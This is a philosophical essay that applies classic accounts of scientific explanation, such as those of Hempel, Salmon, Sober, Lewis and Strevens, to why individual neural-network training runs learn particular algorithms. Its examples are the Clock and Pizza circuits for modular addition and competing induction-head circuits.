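Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) treats an explanation as an argument that the event was to be expected. In one of its examples, a patient recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection, and the explanation is that he took penicillin and almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin. When the general premise is statistical, it has to make the event highly probable. If 90 per cent is high enough, a seed that ended with Clock has an explanation of this kind. Seed 17, which ended with Pizza, has none, because the recipe did not make that outcome likely.

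Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, objected to Hempel's requirement with the example of a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black one. The requirement allows an explanation of why a spin ends on red but not of why one ends on black. But each red stop is as improbable as the black one, so the requirement also rules out explaining why the wheel stopped at a particular red stop. The same problem arises in modular addition. If a Clock network uses three of the 29 frequencies, and the recipe favours none of them, no particular set of three can turn up in more than one seed in 29. Hempel's requirement would allow an explanation of why the network is a Clock but not of why it has the frequencies that make it work.

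An explanation of Hempel's kind also depends on what people know at the time. In Railton's illustration, 99 per cent of patients with glandular fever develop swollen glands, so Jones's swelling was to be expected. But if we then learn that Jones had the disease before without swelling, and that 90 per cent of such patients don't swell the second time either, his swelling no longer has an explanation. Conversely, if a researcher found that 95 per cent of runs with starting weights similar to seed 17's end with Pizza, seed 17's outcome would gain an explanation.

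In *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference* (1969), Jeffrey held that probable and improbable outcomes of a chance process have the same explanation, which is that the process follows a certain probabilistic law. He made an exception for outcomes so probable that one could act as if they were certain, but Railton saw no good reason for this exception. Applied to the invented recipe, Jeffrey's view gives seed 17 and a Clock seed the same explanation, that both came from a process that gives Clock nine times in ten. This explains the improbable run as well as the probable one, but it can't show why they differ. Jeffrey probably would not have minded, since he preferred to speak of understanding the process rather than knowing why it had a given outcome.

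### Chances that belong to the single case

Railton kept Jeffrey's equal treatment and tried to show that it does explain the single event. His example is a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle during a short interval $t$. Quantum theory yields a law that gives every undisturbed nucleus of this kind the probability

$$1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

of decaying in that interval, where $\tau$ is the mean life, about 6.5 billion years. The nucleus in question was uranium-238 and nothing disturbed it, so it had this probability. For an interval of one year, that is about one in 6.5 billion. Railton then adds, in parentheses, that the nucleus did decay. The addition doesn't follow from the law, and he thinks that no further reason exists. A reason why one chance outcome occurred instead of another would mean that the process wasn't a matter of chance.

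The corresponding explanation of seed 17 would start from a law that every run under the recipe has a 0.1 probability of ending with Pizza. Railton counts such a law as false if the cases divide into groups with different probabilities. He writes that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance." Runs do divide in this way, because the starting weights and the order of the data almost completely determine each outcome. Railton discusses the same possibility for glandular fever, where the figure of 99 per cent only describes the population if the patients without swelling differ from the others in some initial condition.

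An experimenter could make the chance genuine by drawing the starting weights from a device that counts radioactive decays. The draw would then have a real probability of 0.1 of landing in the Pizza basin, and Railton's account would apply. If a pseudorandom generator happened to produce the same starting weights, the two runs would match at every step, yet only the first would have a statistical explanation. Railton could accept this, because only the first run's history contains a chance event. But a researcher who studies training has a reason to look for a different kind of explanation, since the path from the starting weights to Pizza is the same in both runs and involves no chance.

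### Dividing the runs until the probabilities stop changing

In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) explains why a case has some property by taking the class it belongs to, dividing that class by the factors that change the probability of the property, and saying which part the case is in. He no longer treats an explanation as an argument. He imagines a game with two coins that are used equally often. One lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other lands tails 90 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of heads is one half. If the coin biased towards tails lands heads, that coin is part of the explanation, even though it lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1.

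Salmon's account therefore has no difficulty with a 10 per cent outcome. Seed 17 is a problem for it because Salmon wants to keep dividing a class until no further factor changes the probabilities, at which point he calls the class homogeneous. Runs under one recipe are not homogeneous, because their starting weights matter. Salmon calls coin tosses "practically homogeneous" because their initial conditions matter but are too much trouble to measure and use. Training is unusual because the starting weights are on file and a computer can do the calculation by repeating the run. Practical homogeneity is enough for betting but not, in Salmon's view, for a true explanation.

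He also proposed measuring how far a class is from being homogeneous by the average squared difference between the overall probability and the probability within each case's own part, multiplied by a constant. If the parts are sets of starting weights and the data order stays random, the average is the variance of $q_A$, which is the part of the variation between runs that comes from the starting weights. If 10 per cent of runs learn Pizza, this variance is 0.09 when each start always leads to the same algorithm, and zero when every start leads to Pizza one time in ten. In the second case the starting weights do not explain which algorithm seed 17 learned, and the order of the data would have to explain it.

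When the data order is fixed, Salmon's division has only two parts, because no two parts may have the same probability. One contains all the starts that lead to Pizza and the other contains the rest. These parts are the basins of attraction. "Seed 17 ended with Pizza because it started in the Pizza basin" sounds empty, however, and Salmon gives a condition that shows when it is. He considers an urn from which someone draws red balls more often with the left hand. The hand used is a proper factor, because an observer can know it before seeing the ball. The ball's having a colour at the far end of the spectrum from violet is not a proper factor, although it always goes with red. A basin can explain an outcome only if a researcher can describe it without referring to the outcome. A simple inequality describes the basin in the two-variable model of an attention head, but a riddled basin may have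 no useful description at all.

### Sober's argument about natural selection

The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that natural selection explains the make-up of a population but not why an individual has its traits. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, illustrates this argument with a small family tree of organisms that each have one parent. Organism 3 has trait G and leaves two offspring, organisms 4 and 5, which inherit it. Organism 2 has the rival trait B and leaves none. Selection explains why organism 3 had more offspring and therefore why G became common. But if selection had favoured B, organism 4 would either not have existed or would have had G anyway. Sober concludes that selection doesn't explain why organism 4 has G and not B, where the alternative is "the very same individual having different traits" (Helgeson, 2013, *What selection can and cannot explain*).

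Zhong and colleagues filtered their training runs, discarding the networks whose embeddings were not circular. This filter explains why every network in the main plots has circular embeddings, but not why any particular network developed them.

Karen Neander replied that selection is cumulative. A complex trait depends on many genes, and selection for one step towards it makes carriers of that step more numerous, so the next step is more likely to occur in one of them. Past selection can therefore help explain how an organism came to have the whole combination. Sober's defenders answer that his argument still applies to complex traits, because different selection would have produced different organisms rather than given this organism other traits.

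Seeds do not reproduce, and a run that learns Pizza doesn't make it harder for other runs to learn Clock. A share of 10 per cent is a count over 100 separate runs, so nothing among the seeds corresponds to selection. Changing the recipe can usually change the outcome for the same seed, whereas in Sober's argument selection can't change the outcome for the same individual. If one set of starting weights leads to Clock under one weight decay and to Pizza under another, the weight decay explains the difference. Width is an exception. A wider network has more weights, so the starting weights of seed 17 don't fit into it, and the question of what they would have led to there has no straightforward answer.

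Sober's argument fits one change to the recipe quite well. Changing the initialization distribution doesn't move the basins, so it can explain the share of runs with each outcome but not the outcome from a given start. Even this depends on what counts as the same run. Suppose seed 17 makes the random generator produce 0.6 and −1.0, which the recipe multiplies by the standard deviation to get $w$ and $\beta$. In the two-variable model with a push of 0.05, runs learn in context if $w+\beta$ is above −0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the sum is −0.02 and seed 17 learns in context. With 0.2, the sum is −0.08 and it doesn't. If a run is identified by its seed, the initialization distribution helps to explain its outcome. If a run is identified by its starting weights, these are two different runs. The biological dispute involves a similar question, because Sober's argument assumes that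 organism 4 could not have had a different parent.

The analogy is closer within a run, because circuits compete with one another and seeds don't. If the population is the set of candidate circuits in one network, then "this network ended with Pizza" is a fact about the make-up of that population, and Sober allows selection to explain facts of that kind. Circuits don't have offspring, but they gain strength at one another's expense, as in the race between memorization and the induction head. Something like Neander's cumulative effect also occurs when two induction circuits share a first layer, as in the three-layer transformers of Muşat and colleagues. Competition between circuits can therefore help explain the outcome of a single run.

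### Why this outcome rather than that one

Sober's argument depends on what the question contrasts. In his example, a sweet tooth explains why someone ordered dessert but not why they ordered cake rather than ice cream. A contrastive question asks why an event happened rather than some alternative, and the same event can have different explanations depending on the alternative.

In the two-variable model, run B starts at $w = 0.03$ and $\beta = -0.05$ and, with a push of 0.05, learns in context. If the recipe draws each starting value with a standard deviation of 0.05, 76 per cent of runs also learn in context.

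| Fact | Rather than | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Run B learns in context | ending with both variables negative, like a run from $w=-0.06$, $\beta=-0.02$ under the same recipe | starting values (sums of −0.02 and −0.08, with the separatrix at −0.05) |
| Run B learns in context | ending with both variables negative, as it does with no push | the push |
| 76% of runs learn in context | 50% | the push |
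| 76% of runs learn in context | 92% | a standard deviation of 0.05 and not 0.025 |

The recipe determines that 76 per cent of runs learn in context, and the starting values determine which ones. But the second row shows that the recipe can also explain the outcome of some individual runs. Without the push, 50 per cent of runs would learn in context, and in this model adding it never turns a success into a failure. The push therefore makes the difference for 26 per cent of runs, about a third of those that succeed. It does not affect whether a run that starts at $w+\beta = 0.07$ learns in context.

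In a real network, an experimenter could not tell from the shares alone that 26 per cent of starts switch to in-context learning. A rise from 50 to 76 per cent could also come from 40 starts in a hundred switching to it and 14 switching away. The experimenter would have to train the same starts under both recipes and compare each pair of runs.

Sober's argument relies on the rule that a cause explains why one thing happened rather than another only if changing that cause would have produced the other thing. Birch thinks this rule is wrong. Suppose a traveller can't get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the drivers in Paris are on strike. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would have been enough alone, so by the rule neither one explains the failure. Birch also considers a moth that is dark because its parents had the dark allele. If selection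 against pale moths was so strong that pale parents would have died young, the moth would not have existed had its parents been pale. The rule then implies, absurdly, that the parents' genes don't help to explain the moth's colour.

Training can produce the same situation. Suppose a run starts at $w+\beta = -0.15$ with no push and fails to learn in context. Raising the start to −0.05 would not have been enough, because the separatrix is at zero. Adding a push of 0.10 to the original start would not have been enough either, because it moves the separatrix only to −0.10. Making both changes would have worked. By the simple rule, neither the low start nor the missing push explains the failure. Birch prefers Michael Strevens's procedure, in which one identifies the most plausible way the alternative could have come about, then cites what would have had to be different. If that way includes both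 changes, both belong in the explanation. Birch uses the procedure to argue that selection can help to explain the traits of individuals after all. Applying it to training is harder because it depends on which way is most plausible, and a large enough change to the start alone would also have worked.

### What the explanation should be of

The best argument for explaining the distribution of outcomes rather than single runs is that the distribution is stable. A laboratory with a different random-number generator would again find that about 10 per cent of runs learn Pizza, though seed 17 would probably not be one of them. A researcher's choice of recipe also sets this share, but not the outcome of a particular run. *A Model of Causal, Statistical Explanation in Evolutionary Biology* treats an explanation as the derivation of a later distribution from an initial distribution and a mechanism.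 The formula that calculates a share from the initialization distribution and the basins has this form, and it works even when single runs are practically unpredictable. But this view does little to help someone who has to work with the network from seed 17 and wants to know why it learned Pizza.

Someone who wants to explain single runs can argue that training is deterministic, so each run either began in the Pizza basin or did not, and the share of Pizza runs is a count of those that did. On this view, the 10 per cent is what a researcher reports before looking at the starting weights, much as the 99 per cent in Railton's medical example may hide a difference between patients. Experiments can also support explanations of single runs, because a researcher can replay seed 17 with one thing changed. But explaining 100 runs separately would not show why about 10 of the next 100 seeds should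 also end with Pizza. Explaining that requires the size of the basin and the distribution of starting weights.

The third view, that each fact needs its own explanation, is the most convincing of the three. In the two-variable model, both explanations use the same separatrix, but one combines it with the distribution of starting points and the other with a particular starting point. Still, we can have either explanation without the other. In the modular-addition networks of Ding and colleagues, symmetry explains why a frequency survives in a certain share of seeds, but not why it survives in a given run. An experimenter could also lower a frequency's starting signal and train again to show that it survived in one run because that signal was large, without learning anything about the share of seeds in which it survives.

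## Whether phase diagrams and basin models are causal explanations

A phase diagram shows which algorithm is most common at each setting by comparing different runs, not by replaying one run with a single change. A basin model shows which starting points lead to which outcomes. Neither follows a run from one update to the next. A critic could say that they only describe a pattern in the results, as a tide table lists the times of high water without explaining what causes the tides.

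### Equilibrium explanation

Philosophers have had a similar argument about explanations that appeal to an equilibrium. The usual starting point is Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983), which discusses R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose that 40 males and 60 females produce 120 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males average three offspring each and females two. If the ratio is the same when the next generation breeds, a parent with ten sons can expect 30 grandchildren and a parent with ten daughters only 20. Genes for having sons therefore spread, and their advantage shrinks as the numbers even out. If males are more common, the same argument favours daughters. *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* sets out this argument and concludes that 1:1 is the equilibrium, since a population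 moves towards it from either side.

Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio doesn't mention what the ratio was a thousand generations ago or how it has changed since. The old ratio began the process that led to the present one, but other starting ratios would have led to the same result. Sober concluded that an event's cause can be statistically irrelevant to its explanation.

Suárez and Deulofeu (2019), in *Equilibrium Explanation as Structural Non-Mechanistic Explanations*, contrast Sober's view with that of Kuorikoski (2007), who holds that explanations of single events are causal even when they come from equilibrium models. An example in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* helps show why. A cup of coffee is at a certain temperature because the office is at that temperature and the cup has been there for hours. Suppose the office is at 20 degrees, the coffee started at 90, and the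 gap halves every half-hour. After four hours the coffee is 0.3 degrees warmer than the room. If it had started at 60 degrees, it would now be only about 0.1 degrees cooler, but if the office had been 5 degrees warmer, the coffee would be about 5 degrees warmer too. The explanation cites the office temperature as a cause and leaves out the starting temperature because it hardly affects the result.

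Suárez and Deulofeu side with Sober. They discuss a model of bacteria that live in people for decades, in which equilibria in cells, tissues and whole populations support one another. Because this system absorbs disturbances, they argue that its mathematical structure explains its behavior without any role for causes. But a system can absorb a change in its state and still respond to a change in its parameters. The coffee returns to 20 degrees after someone warms the cup, but settles at 25 if someone turns up the heating. In training, the experimenter sets the parameters directly, so the causal reading fits better.

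Sober's description applies to the network in Nguyen and Reddy's two-variable model. When labels are assigned at random, the network ends up learning in context whatever its starting values, unless it memorizes the labels first. Like the coffee's starting temperature, these values aren't needed in the explanation. The number of items in the training data plays a role like the office temperature's.

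### When there are several basins

With two basins, the start matters again, but only through which basin it lies in. In the two-variable model with a push of 0.05, a run that starts at $w = 0.03$ and $\beta = -0.05$ learns in context, and so does one that starts at $w = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$. An equilibrium explanation covers what these runs share, given that they started on the same side of the separatrix. It can't explain why they learned in context when another run ended with both variables negative. The starting values are causes of that difference in the ordinary sense, because moving them across the separatrix changes the outcome.

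A run's exact starting point can also matter within one basin if time is short. In the simplified equations, a run's distance from the separatrix, measured by $w+\beta+0.05$, grows by a factor of 2.7 in each unit of time. A run that starts at a distance of 0.1 reaches 1 after 2.3 units, while one that starts at 0.001 takes 6.9. If the network finishes memorizing after five units, the second run never learns in context, even though it started in the right basin.

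The coffee example has the same requirement, since the explanation relies on the cup having been there for hours. An equilibrium explanation doesn't apply to the split that Gibson and colleagues saw near 94 Markov chains, because both groups of networks were probably still moving towards the same final algorithm. An equilibrium could explain where they would end up, but not why they differed when the experimenters measured them.

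### Lewis on causal history

Lewis holds in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, the causes of each of these, and so on. Nobody could describe all of it, so every explanation gives only a part. The information can name a cause or describe the process in abstract terms. It can also be negative. For example, if a CIA agent was in the room when a head of state dropped dead, "just coincidence" explains his presence by ruling out a plot.

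A phase diagram meets this standard easily. Lewis counts lasting conditions, such as the presence of copper in a sample, as events that can be causes, so an attention rate of 0.1 can be part of a run's causal history. Where one algorithm occupies a whole region, the diagram also gives negative information about that history. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, for example, a run with far more than 10,000 items didn't need an unusual starting point to learn in context.

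Lewis extends the account to kinds of events, which we explain by describing what their causal histories have in common. The description may hold only for most cases, as when we describe what usually happens in a storm. "Circular networks with little attention usually learn Pizza" is an explanation of this kind.

Lewis's account also shows where a phase diagram is weak as an explanation. He says true information can still be unsatisfactory if it rules out few possible histories, or if the histories it leaves open are too unlike one another. At a setting where half the seeds learn one algorithm and half learn the other, knowing the recipe does little to narrow down a run's history. Knowing that a run started above a smooth basin boundary is much better, because it leaves open a set of similar histories. In a riddled basin, the starting points are scattered among others that lead elsewhere,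 so knowing that a run started in the basin leaves open a great many histories with little in common.

An outcome share needs separate treatment because it isn't an event. Lewis discusses Walt, who is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies. In Lewis's view, the fact that something or other protects Walt has no causes, but one can explain it by pointing to the antibodies and saying how he got them. Similarly, "30 of 100 seeds ended with Pizza" is a fact about 100 events, and information about their histories explains it. All the histories share the recipe. A basin model adds how the starting weights are spread across the separatrix, which summarizes how the histories differ.

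### Woodward on interventions

James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock developed a different theory, interventionism. *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* (Rescorla, 2018) applies it to psychology. On this view, a psychological explanation specifies how behaviour would have differed if an intervention had altered certain factors. An intervention changes one factor and affects the outcome only through that factor. A tide table does not explain the tides under this theory, because it lists no cause that someone could alter to change them.

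Phase diagrams do well as causal explanations because they can be used to answer questions about what would happen if the training recipe were different. Zhong and colleagues set the attention rate themselves in each run plotted on the map of attention and width, and the fitted curve gives an expected share for settings that nobody has tried.

A phase diagram's causal explanation can only be as specific as the interventions used to make the diagram. Changing the attention rate or the width in the 2023 experiment altered several things at once, so the diagram doesn't show which of them determined the algorithm the network learned.

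A more serious problem for explaining single runs is that each point on the phase diagram has a different start, so the diagram can't show what seed 17 would have learned at a different attention rate. Basin maps instead show how the outcome depends on the start. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* sets the starting strengths of two induction circuits at random and keeps the training recipe fixed, so its result doesn't show how the winning circuit would depend on the data or the optimizer.

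### Strevens on difference-making

Michael Strevens's account begins with a causal model that contains everything that led to an outcome. One then removes parts or makes them less specific, as long as the model still guarantees the outcome. The remaining parts are the ones that made a difference.

For the run that starts at $w = 0.03$ and $\beta = -0.05$ with a push $b = 0.05$, the full model includes the exact starting values, the number of items in the input, the speed of memorization and every update.

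- The individual updates can go, since the equations and the start imply them.
- The number of items and the speed of memorization affect only how fast the run moves, so "memorization leaves enough time" can replace them.
- The starting values and the push can't both go, but the condition $w+\beta+b > 0$ can replace their exact sizes.

The result is the basin model. By Strevens's standard it is a better explanation than the complete training log, which contains many details that made no difference. What the procedure removes depends on the run. For a run that starts at $w+\beta = 0.07$, it also removes the push, because the run would have learned in context without it.

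On Strevens's account, a phase diagram is right to leave out the initialization in regions where every initialization leads to the same algorithm. At a boundary, this omission is a flaw because the training recipe alone no longer guarantees the outcome. The main problem is that Strevens's procedure requires a causal model, and a curve fitted to the training runs isn't one. The logistic curve gives the probability of Pizza at an attention rate of 0.3 but doesn't represent anything that happens during training. On this account, the 2023 phase diagram identifies factors that a good explanation should include, but not the process that connects them to the outcome.

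Strevens also requires that the processes covered by one explanation resemble each other. Otherwise a long list of alternatives joined by "or" would count as a deep explanation. This separates him from Sober on the 94 Markov chains. Even if every network ends up recognizing chains from pairs of states, some get there through the induction head and others through a cruder form of memorization. Sober could say that the route is irrelevant because the end is the same. For Strevens, a single explanation of both routes would have to identify something they share, such as the gradient that still favours memorizing after each intermediate stage.

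### How much each example supplies

The main examples differ in which of these demands they meet.

| | Attention and width | Three induction heads | Boundary near 94 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the experimenters varied | recipe | starting strengths of two circuits | number of chains, and the speed of each circuit |
| Account of the process | verbal | a few variables that describe training, with a proof | two traced circuits and an equation offered as an intuition |
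| Test of that account | Pizza at width 1024 after several tries | plots of 12 runs | both changes moved the boundary as predicted |
| Repeated seeds | none on the map | none at the same start | 64 at the boundary, but four for the test with the slowed induction head |

The attention-rate map has the least developed account of the process. Zhong and colleagues propose that a network learns Clock when attention is "more prominent" and Pizza when the linear layers are. This resembles a doctor's remark that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. Lewis points out that even this remark gives some information, since it rules out, for example, that opium is inert and merchants secretly drug anyone who takes it. Their explanation is considerably more informative, because the Clock algorithm has to multiply and attention can do that. But Zhong and colleagues have no measure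 of prominence apart from the settings they vary, so they can't check whether prominence links width to the outcome. An experimenter could compare how strongly the early gradients change the attention weights and the linear layers, then test whether the ratio predicts the algorithm at widths and attention rates outside the original map.

Zhong and colleagues do suggest an answer to a related question, which is how a Pizza network comes to use particular circles. Each main circle in their Pizza example has a partner circle, and pairs of inputs that are nearly opposite on the main circle are close together on the partner. They conjecture that the main circles begin as "lottery tickets", parts of the random starting network that happen to train well, that the partners then form to cover the nearly opposite pairs, which the main circles handle poorly, and that weight decay later shrinks the partners.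 In the finished network, the partner circles alone give 16.7 per cent accuracy. This is a causal history in Lewis's sense, but they inferred it from the finished network. Copies of the network saved earlier in training would show whether the partners formed after the main circles.

The map of three induction heads gives a lottery-ticket explanation of single runs. Suppose the circuit in layers 2 and 3 won a run in which $\beta_{23}$ started high. If the network would have ended differently from a low value, the high starting value explains the outcome. Muşat and his co-authors claim only a partial explanation of why some starting values win, in a simplified setup that kept the weights on a few directions throughout training.

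The Markov-chain boundary is the best supported of the three. Gibson and colleagues identified the circuits by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average over a batch and measuring how much the predictions changed. Networks restricted to those circuits, with minor alterations, kept much of their performance. The researchers then slowed one circuit and sped up its rival, and the boundary moved in the expected direction both times. These experiments provide the process that Lewis's account needs and the interventions on it that Woodward's needs. They also partly meet Strevens's requirement, since they show that the speeds of the circuits make a difference.

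Even here, the equation explains the boundary but not each seed's outcome, because it doesn't identify which seeds will form an induction head in time. Nguyen and Reddy's model makes a stronger quantitative prediction, because it predicted how the threshold grows with input length and almost matched the measured exponent.

### Objections and replies

The labels "Clock" and "Pizza" have no effect on training. Distance irrelevance tends to rise with the attention rate whatever the networks are called, and a researcher could plot its average at each setting without any labels. The boundary between Clock and Pizza does depend on the labels, since changing a threshold moves it and McCracken and colleagues' definition of an algorithm removes it. A critic could infer that the boundary reflects the labels and not a causal fact about training, but the rise in distance irrelevance would remain. The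 objection has more force when a category lumps unlike things together. Lewis denies that any event consists in a match's being "struck in the evening or twirled in the morning", so on his view no such event causes the match to light. "Neither Clock nor Pizza" may be a category of this sort, because it covers networks whose embeddings have many different shapes, and there may be no single cause of ending up in it.

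A phase diagram also holds for only one initialization distribution. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate but drew the initial weights in the same general way each time, and in the two-variable model the share of runs that reach each solution depends strongly on how spread out the starting values are. Counting the distribution as part of the training recipe makes the diagram correct for that recipe but limits what it explains. Basin models handle this better, because changing the distribution doesn't move the separatrix, so one can use it to compute the new share.

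The share of runs that learn each algorithm can also depend only weakly on the distribution of starting weights. Suppose a network has one weight, and the starting values that lead to Pizza form narrow stripes covering 30 per cent of every interval of length 0.01. Almost exactly 30 per cent of runs will then learn Pizza, whether the starting weight is drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2. For the same reason, a roulette wheel gives about the same proportion of reds however hard the croupier tends to spin it. If basins were finely mixed in the same proportions everywhere, single runs would be hard to predict, but the shares would be easy to reproduce under different starting distributions. Nobody has shown that the basins of the algorithms discussed here are mixed in this way.

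Many philosophers would object that a phase diagram lists conditions and omits the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes the new mechanism, a school of thought that explains an outcome by the causal mechanism that produces it. The 2023 map doesn't meet this requirement, for the reasons already given. An interventionist would reply that people had causal knowledge when they knew that striking matches lights them, long before they knew about oxygen. The reply is right, but we need to know the process to predict cases outside the tested range. The mechanism near 94 chains implies that any change that slows the induction head should raise the boundary, including changes that Gibson and colleagues never tried.

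Sometimes the right explanation cites a limit rather than a process. Lewis gives the example of a collapsing star that stops, without anything pushing back on it, because the Pauli exclusion principle allows no more compact state. Gibson and colleagues attribute the boundary near 7,000 chains to a limit of this kind. If they are right, networks above that boundary keep counting pairs because they can't reliably store and look up the chains, and describing competition between circuits would add little. The limit still has a cause in the recipe, because the experimenter chooses the network's size.

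All of these examples come from small networks. Zhong and colleagues list their reliance on one task as a limitation, and Gibson and colleagues used two layers and 64-dimensional representations. The explanations can be correct for small networks without applying to large ones, and the evidence on how far they extend is mixed. Nguyen and Reddy took a growth rate from networks without attention and used it successfully in transformers. Muşat and his co-authors proved a theorem that covers transformers with any number of layers and heads, and they argue that it extends to ones with MLP layers. But their unconstrained five-layer networks also relied on helper directions that belong to no standard induction circuit. A large network might contain many such helpers, which would make a race between two circuits too simple a description.

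A different objection applies to the account of Wurgaft and colleagues, in which networks trade off loss against complexity. It may explain why a strategy suits the data without explaining how a training run reached it. Biologists use similar models to explain a trait as the best available compromise. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that many of these optimality models are highly idealized equilibrium explanations that don't accurately represent causes. *Optimality Explanations* describes the opposing view, held by Sober among others, that they are "censored" causal explanations, which leave out some causes but describe others.

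Lewis gives an example that closely parallels the trade-off. A beam of light passes through a certain point in a block of glass because that point is on the quickest path to where the beam comes out, though the light doesn't compare paths. Lewis isn't sure this explains anything, but if it does, it is because the listener knows that the beam bends according to the glass at each point and that the quickest-path rule follows from this. The corresponding premise for networks would be a reason why gradient descent acts as if it weighed loss against complexity. One candidate is Mingard and colleagues' finding that training reaches functions roughly in proportion to their probability under random sampling.

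Without that premise, the trade-off omits something that matters at the boundary near 94 chains, since slowing the induction head moved that boundary. It may omit less about the later, gradual drift from generalizing to memorizing. Training the same networks with several optimizers would help show how much. If the drift happened at the same training loss each time, the trade-off would contain most of the relevant causal information; otherwise, part of the explanation would lie in the optimizer.
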